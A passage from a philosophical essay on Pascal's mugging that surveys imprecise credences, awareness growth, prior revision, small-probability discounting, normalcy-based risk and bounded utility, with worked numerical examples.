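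Pascal's problem comes from the bottom of the range. If his range runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, it includes both Ben's credence and Ann's. Twenty correctly called coin tosses raise the top to about 10⁻¹⁰ but leave the bottom at zero, so maximality still permits him to refuse any promise, and maximin still requires him to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal for dropping probability functions that made the evidence extremely improbable. After twenty calls, this would not remove the zero, because Ben and Ann both gave the calls a probability of about one in a million. After a hundred calls it might, because Ben gave those a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, compared with Ann's 10⁻¹⁶.

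### Turning down a certain gain

Elga's objection concerns decisions. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 percent, you care only about money, and you know that someone will offer you two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. With a precise credence, you would take at least one, because A is favorable at any credence below 60 percent and B at any credence above 40 percent. With the range of credences, the expected gain from A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and the expected gain from B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits you to refuse each bet, and maximin requires it if you consider the bets one at a time. Under either rule, you may end up with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Elga concludes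 that a perfectly rational agent has precise credences.

The same thing can happen to Pascal. After the mugger makes his usual offer, a second stranger offers two happy days now in exchange for 10¹⁸ happy days if the mugger is honest. Accepting both offers brings one happy day for certain. But by the functions in Pascal's set, the second offer is worth anything from −98 to 2 days, so he may refuse both. (Cara would refuse both too, since she could lose by accepting either one alone.)

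One remedy is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that you would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and it is hard to see how evidence too thin for a precise credence could support a precise price. The midpoint also does not help Pascal, because half of 10⁻¹⁶ still makes the mugger's promise worth 50 days.

Another remedy is to judge the two choices together, since every probability function prefers accepting both bets to refusing both. Elga objects that bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not you have already refused A. He thinks that if you care only about money and your opinion about rain has not changed, rationality cannot require you to take B in one case and let you refuse it in the other.

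According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, showed that one kind of rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered that this rule leads to odd choices in other cases, and that rules that permit refusing both bets are legitimate. According to Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Sarah Moss replies that an agent identifies with one precise credence when she has to decide, so she needs no special rule. If Pascal does this, whether he pays the mugger depends on which credence he identifies with.

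The encyclopedia also argues that imprecise credences might still be the right response to thin evidence, even if no decision rule for them were satisfactory. People who cannot rank two very different goods can miss guaranteed gains in the same way, and few would conclude that all goods must be comparable. This is a fair defense of ranges as a description of belief, but it is less useful to Pascal, who wanted a range to help him decide what to do.

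### Choosing for other reasons

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, thinks it is a strength of a rule that it leaves many choices open. His main example is whether pausing the development of artificial intelligence would lower the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. A pause might give safety researchers more time, but it might also let less careful developers catch up. Someone who has weighed many such considerations may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or raise it, and yet not think the two equally likely. If forced to guess, she might say that a pause would help, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

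She responds differently to small pieces of evidence than someone who thinks the two effects equally likely. Suppose an open letter supporting a pause had 34,000 signatures when she last considered the question, and now has 40,000. This should tip someone who was exactly balanced toward the pause. But if her credence ranges widely on both sides of one half, every probability in that range rises slightly and some remain below one half, so she still has no settled view.

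One objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, because the opinions they represent are vague, but considers a range less arbitrary than a single number.

When maximality permits several acts, DiGiovanni recommends choosing between them on grounds other than their total consequences, such as non-consequentialist moral rules. If Pascal's range includes zero, he could refuse the mugger because he needs the money for his family or disapproves of extortion, and he would not have to reconsider each time the mugger promised more. But someone with the same range who likes to take people at their word may hand over her wallet, and neither would have grounds under maximality to criticize the other.

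Maximality also permits you to refuse when refusing would be monstrous. Suppose you can certainly save a child from drowning, but one probability function in your set makes the rescue more likely to cause 10¹⁸ deaths than to prevent them, by a margin of 10⁻¹⁶. By that function, the rescue has an expected net loss of 99 lives, so maximality permits you to walk on. Remote possibilities no longer determine what you must do, but they still prevent the certain benefit from settling the choice. DiGiovanni accepts that maximality permits a very wide variety of acts when we judge them impartially by all their consequences. He attributes this to the attempt to judge acts that way rather than to maximality. You still have a strong reason to save the child, but it has to come from something like a duty to people in front of you.

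### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The priors discussed so far give a range only if someone chooses to use one. Wyeth and Hutter find that the simplicity prior used by AIXI is already imprecise in one way. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so they keep their share of the prior. After a given history, the prior might therefore give a probability of 0.5 to a zero coming next and 0.3 to a one, with the remaining 0.2 assigned to neither.

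We can read the missing 0.2 as the chance that the history ends there, which researchers often equate with the agent's death. The agent then needs a utility for each history that ends, and can calculate expected utility in the usual way. Or we can read the missing 0.2 as total ignorance about what comes next. It could then be split between the two symbols in any proportion, so the credence in a zero runs from 0.5 to 0.7. For this second reading, Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which gives the lowest expected utility among the probability distributions this allows, so an agent that maximizes it follows maximin.

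The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe act gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky act gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so that continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it. The readings agree when zero is a possible reward and none is negative, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, as with death.

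A continuous utility function still guarantees that a best policy exists on either reading. On the death reading, continuity also covers histories that end, so stopping extremely late must be worth nearly as much as never stopping. An agent that regards any end as a disaster, however late, does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not true in general on the death reading.

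Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they say that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff proposed a third option, which is roughly to ignore hypotheses once they stop predicting and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. This resembles leaving out worlds that have no credence, and it needs a justification for the same reason.

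None of these options would let an agent with unbounded utility resist the mugger. The worlds that match the past and then deliver enormous rewards can continue making predictions forever, so they keep at least their original weight however the agent interprets the missing probability. If their contributions to expected utility add up to infinity, they do so under every function in the set. Unlimited harms create a further problem for an agent that follows maximin, because any missing probability, however small, could belong to continuations so bad that the lowest expectation is minus infinity. If every policy leaves some probability missing, maximin cannot rank the policies.

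## Hypotheses that the agent had not considered before

An agent's prior, whether it uses single probabilities or ranges, covers only the hypotheses the agent has considered. Until the mugger speaks, Pascal has probably never thought about a being who runs our world as a simulation and sells lives for small sums, so he has not yet assigned any probability to the story. Coming to consider a new hypothesis is called awareness growth.

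In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) describe someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. She thinks the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If she then realizes that its language might be easy or difficult, each of her possibilities splits in two, which is called refinement. If she realizes that the film might be a drama, she adds possibilities that exclude the old ones, which is called expansion.

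An agent who has considered only thrillers and comedies cannot use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable a drama is, because the theorem turns a prior into a new credence and she has no prior for dramas. If we say instead that her prior was zero, because her credences in thrillers and comedies already added up to 1, her credence in a drama stays at zero whenever she applies the theorem. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that a Bayesian's universe of possibilities only shrinks, since she learns by ruling possibilities out. Columbus presumably considered that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but he could not have considered discovering a new continent.

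### Reserving some probability for "something else"

The moviegoer could have prepared for this by keeping, say, 10 percent of her credence for "some other genre". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this kind of hypothesis a catch-all. When she thought of dramas, she could have moved part of that 10 percent to them and left her other credences unchanged.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can say how probable a catch-all hypothesis ("none of the above") is. To test it against evidence, you would need to know how likely the evidence is if some theory nobody has thought of is true. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that an agent can make sense of "none of the above" without some grasp of the full range of possibilities, which she lacks. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) therefore models an agent who knows that she is overlooking some hypotheses but cannot shift any probability to them because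 she does not know which they are.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) replies that we can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing which hypotheses it contains. Suppose a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry collections. You have good reason to think the book is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories were later abandoned may be confident that some unknown theory will replace today's.

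This is a good defense of giving the catch-all a probability, but it does not help Pascal much. He needs a probability for the mugger's particular story, while the physicist has no idea which theory will replace today's. If Pascal reserved one in a million for everything he had not thought of, the mugger's story could get at most that much, but a large enough promised reward would make up for any probability above zero.

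The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", also needs a utility. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who assign a utility to consequences that they expect to discover but cannot yet imagine. If utility is unbounded, Pascal has no obvious way to choose a finite utility for the catch-all, because it includes the mugger's story and every larger promise that anyone might make. His expected utility may then be undefined even before the mugger makes his offer.

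### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose reverse Bayesianism, the rule that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion to how probable they were. Suppose Pascal was 95 percent confident that the stranger would disappear with his wallet and 5 percent confident that the stranger would laugh and give it back. After hearing about the magic powers, Pascal should still think the first outcome 19 times as likely as the second.

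But the ratio is the same whether Pascal gives the new story a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻³⁰. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities. In Pascal's case, it leaves open the probability of the new story, which his decision depends on.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the old ratios may reasonably change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just a warm friendship. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair less likely than before, relative to a warm friendship. Similarly, the mugger's strange story might make Pascal think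 that he is dealing with a joking philosopher rather than a thief.

A defender could say that you first become aware of the party while keeping your old ratios, and then, in a second step, learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step contains nothing you could learn from.

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) describes two cases in which the probabilities start out the same but should change differently. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from his live-in landlord. You hear singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to each of them being the singer. It then occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, and then realize that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

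Suppose you give the new possibility 0.2 in each case. The most natural way to make room for it is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second tenant | Not considered | 0.2 |
| *Any tenant* | *0.5* | *0.6* |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.2 |
| *Tails* | *0.5* | *0.5* |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises. In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally likely, and only "lion" becomes less likely. If you had to keep every old ratio, "Bob" and "a tenant" would have to stay equal, as would "lion" and "tails", so the second tenant and Stonehenge would both get zero probability. No rule that uses only your earlier credences can give both natural answers, because those credences were the same in the two examples.

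Mahtani concludes that you already had some attitude to the possibilities you had not consciously considered. For example, a second tenant would hardly surprise you if you were visiting Bob for the first time, but would astonish you if you had often stayed in his small flat. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) concludes instead that we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how credence should be spread over it. There may be no single correct rule, since Richard Pettigrew found that the standard arguments for updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem support different rules when applied to awareness growth.

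If Mahtani is right, Pascal may have been disposed to dismiss stories like the mugger's before he heard one. That would explain why he refuses, but the disposition could still be unreasonable.

### Whether naming a hypothesis makes it more probable

The mugger's story is one of a vast number he could have told. In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a town of a million people. The police have no clues, but a detective proposes that they consider Mortimer Snodgrass. If the detective picked the name at random, the probability that Mortimer is guilty is still one in a million. But people tend to look for confirmation. Suppose two other detectives propose a man with black hair and a woman with blonde hair, and a witness then says that the killer's hair was brown. The police may arrest Mortimer because he is the only suspect with brown hair. If half the town has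 brown hair, his probability of guilt has risen only to one in 500,000.

Yudkowsky argues that most of the evidence for a true hypothesis is needed just to single it out for consideration. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only about four more to make one of them more likely than not to contain it. An agent who takes a hypothesis seriously because somebody mentioned it has skipped the evidence needed to single it out.

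Pascal can divide the credence he reserved for hypotheses he had not considered among the mugger's story and its rivals, such as stories about beings who reward refusal, whistling or wearing a hat. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to specify, it has up to 10¹⁰⁰ rivals of the same length. With that many rivals, an equal share of a reserved credence of one in a million would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. Hearing the mugger tell this story rather than another may change that figure, but only by the likelihood ratio of his testimony.

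Dividing credence equally among stories of the same length is close to using a simplicity prior, and it has the same weakness, because a slightly longer story can promise a vastly larger reward.

Yudkowsky's principle resembles the further-justification thesis because it requires evidence before you bring a hypothesis to anyone's attention. But Mortimer still has some probability of being the killer. The police ignore him because they have just as much reason to investigate any other resident and cannot investigate everyone. Suppose the killer was about to poison the reservoir and kill all million residents, and an hour's work would show whether Mortimer was the killer and stop him if he was. That hour would save one life in expectation, and so would an hour spent on any other resident. Under the principle, the police should not single Mortimer out, but they have no reason to treat a one-in-a-million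 chance as zero. If Pascal follows the principle, he has to give the unmentioned stories the same consideration as the mugger's. He could ignore them all, or he could include them all in his calculations, where the sum of their contributions may not converge.

### Evidence that one only imagines

In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against drawing "glowing word-pictures of confirming observations" that have not happened. The mugger in *Pascal’s Muggle* does this when he asks his victim to imagine a rift opening in the sky. One version of his argument depends on how likely the rift is to appear. Another, which he calls the method of imaginary updates, does not:

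1. If Pascal saw the rift, he would take seriously the claim that five dollars will save 3↑↑↑3 people. Say he would give it even odds.
2. Nothing he could see in a lifetime has a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power 10²⁶.
3. His new odds would be his present odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so his present odds are at least 1 to 10 to the power 10²⁶.

Dividing 3↑↑↑3 by that number leaves it practically unchanged, so Pascal should pay at once, under a perfectly normal sky.

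The argument holds only if Pascal would be right to react to the rift as he expects to. A man who knows that a hypnotist could convince him he is Napoleon doesn't have to give that idea any credence now, because he doesn't think his future belief would be reasonable. Pascal could likewise discount his future reaction by predicting that he would be too frightened to think clearly.

Yudkowsky does not adopt this solution. He thinks it would be sensible to be persuaded by a real rift, but he again replies that he would then revise the prior itself, and only if he really saw the rift, because such strong evidence against a good prior should be extremely rare. If your priors are well calibrated and you see one piece of evidence a day, you should expect to wait about ten billion days, or 27 million years, before you see ten-billion-to-one evidence for a false claim you had singled out in advance.

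His comparison with a lemma that makes a theorem's proof obvious supports revising a prior, but it doesn't support treating seeing the rift differently from imagining it. If someone describes the lemma and you see that the theorem follows, you should raise your credence in the theorem at once, even if you only imagined the steps. Likewise, if imagining the rift showed Pascal that his argument for a low prior was mistaken, he should revise the prior at once.

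A real rift would give Pascal evidence about his own reliability, which an imagined one can't. He would learn that something he thought practically impossible had happened, so he would have good reason to distrust the method he used to judge it so. This is a better defense of Yudkowsky's position than the lemma. Still, Pascal now knows how he would respond to the rift, so he cannot treat his change of mind as unforeseeable. In a talk at Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, Stefánsson argued that there are hardly any general rules for responding to awareness growth, but surprisingly strict ones for how you may *expect* to respond to it.

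### Whether an agent may abandon a prior at will

If Pascal may replace his prior whenever it proves inconvenient, he can start with any prior he likes. Permission to revise is only an excuse unless there is a rule for when to revise the prior and what to replace it with. Yudkowsky admits that this part of his proposal is "formally a tad underspecified".

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2012) gives a rule for replacing a prior. An agent has several possible priors, a weight for each, and a threshold. She starts with the prior that has the greatest weight and updates it by Bayes' theorem as long as it assigned the evidence a probability above the threshold. Otherwise, she updates the weights by Bayes' theorem and adopts the prior that now has the greatest weight.

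Suppose Pascal's threshold is one in a million and he has two possible priors:

| | Strict prior | Relaxed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the mugger is honest | 1/3↑↑↑3 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability that the sky opens | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weight × probability that the sky opens | About 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

He starts with the strict prior and refuses to pay. If the sky opens, the strict prior has failed his test, and the relaxed prior now has about 500 million times as much weight. He adopts it and becomes practically certain that the mugger is honest. Imagining the rift does not affect the weights, which change only when he receives evidence.

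Pascal fixed the priors, weights and threshold in advance, so he isn't abandoning a prior at will. The rule would also help the gambler who expected 90 percent heads as firmly as if he had seen a billion tosses. His prior gave a probability below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to getting only half heads in a million tosses, so he would drop it if he had a better one in reserve. The rule doesn't make people change priors over trivial surprises. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability just under one in a million, but if both priors treat the coin as fair, reconsidering them doesn't change their weights.

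Real people seem to behave somewhat like this. In an experiment by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, participants did not systematically depart from the old ratios when an unforeseen event left parts of the old world in place, but they eventually replaced their whole model when a complete change of regime was possible.

Someone who changes priors in this way breaks Bayes' rule, and a bookmaker who can predict the change can profit from it. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that if such changes are rare, the agent is exposed only to "small" Dutch books. For example, if Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the sky opening and would lose $50 if it did, his expected loss is negligible. But the expected loss is sure to be small only if the stakes are limited. If he could bet in happy days and lose 5 × 10²⁹ of them when the sky opened, his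 expected loss would be five billion days.

An agent might also abandon her prior without real evidence, contrary to what Yudkowsky suggests. Schipper (2025) extends Ortoleva's rule to awareness growth, so that an agent who is slightly unsure of her prior may drop it just because she has become aware of something new. Under a rule like this, hearing the mugger's story might be enough to move Pascal from the strict prior to the relaxed one.

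If he does switch to a new prior, it must also fall fast enough as the payoffs grow. Once he accepts that the mugger can save 3↑↑↑3 people, he has to assign a probability to the mugger being able to save 3↑↑↑↑3, and the relaxed prior may leave his expected utilities undefined. Revising his prior lets him respond sensibly to the open sky, but he still needs a way to choose which priors to keep in reserve.

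Even before the sky opens, Pascal refuses only because he uses the prior with the greatest weight and ignores the relaxed prior, which he gives a 1 percent chance of being right. If he averaged the two priors by their weights, his credence in the mugger's honesty would be at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹¹, and the 10¹⁸ happy days promised in Bostrom's story would have an expected value of at least ten million happy days.

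## Ignoring remote possibilities and limiting utility

Pascal could also leave his prior alone and change how he uses it. Suppose he still gives Bostrom's mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, but treats any probability below one in a trillion as zero when he makes a decision. The promise is then worth nothing to him, however large it is. Unlike Ben, whose credence is zero, he can still learn. Twenty correctly called coin tosses would raise his credence to about 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the threshold, and he would then have to take the offer seriously.

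Small-probability discounting means ignoring tiny probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game, suggested it in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. In 2014, Nicholas Smith defended a weaker version, in which a rational person may ignore tiny probabilities but does not have to.

One advantage of a threshold over a dogmatic prior is that we can reasonably judge it by the decisions it leads to, since it is a rule for making decisions. If Pascal instead lowers a credence because he wants to keep his wallet, he could be accused of motivated reasoning.

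### Dividing an outcome into unlikely parts

Whether an outcome's probability falls below the threshold depends on how finely Pascal divides the possibilities. Suppose he can play a game that gives him ten more years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that those years could go in many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If Pascal lists them separately and ignores each one, he will not care whether he gets to play.

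If he ignored only outcomes at least a trillion times less likely than the most likely one, he could still ignore an even chance of ten happy years. Suppose a coin flip would give him those years on heads and nothing on tails, and the years could go in ten trillion slightly different, equally likely ways. Each way is ten trillion times less likely than tails, so he would ignore them all.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that a threshold will either make us ignore risks that matter, even when someone is certain to die, or be impossible for ordinary people to apply. For example, suppose a machine is about to kill one person chosen at random from eight billion. If we consider each person's risk separately and ignore risks below one in a billion, we will do nothing to stop it.

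Yoaav Isaacs, Pietro Cibinel and Petra Kosonen have also criticized small-probability discounting. As Kaczmarek summarizes Isaacs's objection, people who ignore small probabilities will turn down long shots worth taking and accept terrible risks for trivial rewards. Suppose Pascal ignores probabilities below one in a million, and a button pays him a penny per press but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing him each time. He will press it whenever he can. Two million presses would earn him $20,000, but he would have about a 63 percent chance of dying before he finished.

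Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, called tail discounting. An agent ranks the possible outcomes of an act from worst to best and ignores both ends of the ranking, up to a probability of, say, one in a trillion at each end. She considers the ends only to break ties. Dividing the outcome of ten happy years into many similar outcomes no longer makes a difference, because they all stay at about the same place in the ranking. The tie-breaking rule lets Pascal accept the mugger's offer when it is free.

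But this version makes Pascal add together the probabilities of all the remote ways paying could go extremely well. He may give this mugger's story only one chance in 10¹⁶ of being true, but if all such stories together have one chance in a billion, he can no longer ignore them. The rule also makes tiny differences in probability matter enormously near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson notes that someone who decides this way may sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) cites Kosonen's work showing that tail discounters can also lose money through a series of trades.

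### Ignoring outlandish worlds

A probability threshold treats all equally improbable events alike, which Kaczmarek thinks is a mistake. He imagines two requests for his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man but pay the warlord, and he thinks many people would too.

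He explains that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would not change our picture of how the world works. He first proposes that an agent may ignore possible worlds far enough from the actual one. She does not know exactly which world is actual, so she measures distance by how much she would have to change her best model of it. Ten heads in a row are improbable but require no change. Changes to the laws of nature count most, so a world where invisible goblins pull objects to the ground is remote, even though rockets would still need fuel there. A world where she is a brain in a vat may break no laws, but it is also remote, because she would be wrong about nearly everything in her own life.

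But she may be unsure which model is right. Kaczmarek considers averaging an event's distance over the models, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose she is evenly divided between two theories of quantum gravity and has built a device that, if turned on, will destroy the world if the first theory is true. If the destruction of the world has a distance of 1 on the first theory and 100 on the second, its average distance is 50.5. That may be far enough to ignore, yet she clearly shouldn't turn the device on.

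He finds an even stranger result with three models and three possible events, A, B and C, when the agent may ignore anything with an average distance above 100:

| | Model 1 (credence 49%) | Model 2 (credence 49%) | Model 3 (credence 2%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event B | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event C | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

She may ignore A and C and bet everything she owns on B, although the only model that makes B a close possibility has a credence of 2 percent. B has the lowest average distance because it isn't extremely far away on any model.

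Kaczmarek therefore tests instead whether an outcome is outlandish, meaning that it happens only in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together get only a tiny share of her credence. She may ignore outlandish outcomes but must use expected value for the rest. Magic that reaches other dimensions is outlandish, but snow in Los Angeles is not, because it is consistent with models she firmly believes. This resembles Levi's distinction between serious possibilities and others, except that Pascal keeps a positive credence in magic and ignores it only when making decisions.

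The revised test still needs a threshold for how small a share of credence counts as tiny. It gives a sensible answer about the physicist in *Pascal's Muggle*. Once her colleague's equations fit all the data, they belong to a model she believes, and she cannot dismiss them just because they imply enormous stakes. But the googolplex future people then count in full. Kaczmarek expects that a mugger who keeps raising his promise will eventually have to claim something outlandish, because there is a limit to what one person can do in the world as we ordinarily understand it. That is plausible for a mugger on the street, but the physicist's best theory sets no such limit on what she can do.

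Kaczmarek also notices a problem with merely *permitting* people to ignore outlandish outcomes. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally unlikely to pay, but one pays twice as much. An agent could ignore the larger reward, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. He suggests we could avoid this by requiring her to ignore both rewards. But if both bets were free, she would then have no reason to prefer the larger reward, unless she used remote outcomes to break ties, as in tail discounting.

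The philosopher Martin Smith also sets the threshold by something other than probability. His *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a theory that lets us ignore a possibility if it is abnormal enough, where an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Winning a fair lottery is very unlikely, but it needs no special explanation because some ticket had to win. Kaczmarek would not let people ignore the chance of saving the children in Moonshot, but he suspects that Smith would.

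*Three conceptions of risk* compares the two ideas with the standard view that risk depends on probability. Risk is greater on the distance view when the nearest world in which the bad event happens is more like ours, and on the normalcy view when the event would be more normal. Ebert, Smith and Durbach reject distance as a measure of risk and think we need both probability and normalcy.

Distance and normalcy are better criteria than probability for ignoring possibilities when someone divides an outcome into parts. An event is as normal as the most normal world in which it happens. If we divide the event, that world still belongs to one of the parts, so at least one part is as normal as the whole. Pascal therefore cannot make an ordinary chance of ten happy years negligible by dividing it into more detailed possibilities.

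But the same feature makes it hard to add risks together. Suppose a ship has a million rivets, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and any failure would be abnormal. At least one rivet will almost certainly fail, yet that event is no more normal than the failure of a particular rivet. So someone who may ignore the possibility of each failure may apparently also ignore the near-certainty that one will occur. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object to the normalcy account on the ground that risks add up. Smith (2026) answers in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that reinterpreting the account can avoid such criticisms to some extent.

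### The devil's fifty thousand trades

None of these tests for remote worlds would help Pascal if a trustworthy person offered him an enormous prize at known odds. A new prior would not help either, since he would have no doubts about the odds.

Beckstead and Thomas describe such a case. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

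| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you have given up a certain year for a ticket that will almost certainly be worthless. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

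- *Recklessness*: an arbitrarily small chance of some finite payoff is better than any smaller payoff for sure, if the larger one is large enough.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however great, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, the devil can always offer a prize large enough to make the next trade an improvement. In finitely many trades, he can make the probability of winning as small as he likes. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the thesis that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than a sure good.

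Accepting timidity by stopping at some point may be harder than it seems. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change raises the prize to 10,000 lives but adds a 1 percent chance that the rescue equipment will partly fail and save only 999. The second raises the main prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a partial failure to 998. Each further change makes the main prize ten times larger and at worst saves one fewer life. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the equipment fails. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle. It would then also imply that one of the changes was not an improvement, or that a thousand improvements do not add up to an improvement.

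### What a limit on utility costs

Most timid theories place an upper limit on utility. Suppose *x* years of happy life have a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1,000), so that a thousand years provide half the maximum. An agent with this utility function accepts six of the devil's trades and stops with a 99.4 percent chance of a million years. The next ticket offers ten million years, but a million years already provide 99.9 percent of the maximum, so the gain does not justify the extra risk.

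Any limit on utility removes infinite expectations, but to protect Pascal from the mugger, the limit must also be low enough given his credence that the mugger will keep his promise. If that credence is 10⁻¹⁶ and no reward can be worth more than 10¹² times as much as his wallet, the mugger can offer him at most a ten-thousandth of a wallet in expectation. If the limit is 10²⁰ wallets and a reward of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth nearly 10¹⁸ wallets, he has to pay, as he does with unbounded utility.

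An agent who is close to the upper limit of her utility cares very little about getting more. In an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss will give the agent in the devil's story 10²⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ years if she accepts one extra second of misery on tails. By her utility function, the additional years are worth less than a millionth of a second of happy life at the start of the scale, so she turns the offer down. A lower limit on utility has equally odd effects. An agent whose life is already almost as bad as possible will risk vastly prolonging her misery for a tiny chance of avoiding it.

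If the limit applies to the total value of the world, it also makes her choices depend on people she cannot affect. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter if enough wonderful lives had already been lived in distant galaxies, so she would need to find out about those lives before she could decide how much good a charity does.

Limiting utility doesn't prevent someone from betting on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They compare a policy that would benefit everyone alive if the official history is true with one that would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, total utility is already so close to the limit that benefiting everyone adds almost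 nothing. The second policy may therefore have the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues from problems of this kind that we should accept fanaticism. One problem is that someone who denies it may have to make a judgment that she knows she would reject if she learned more. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the objections apply only to implausible versions of the moderate view and that the others apply to fanaticism too.

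### Unbounded utility and dominance

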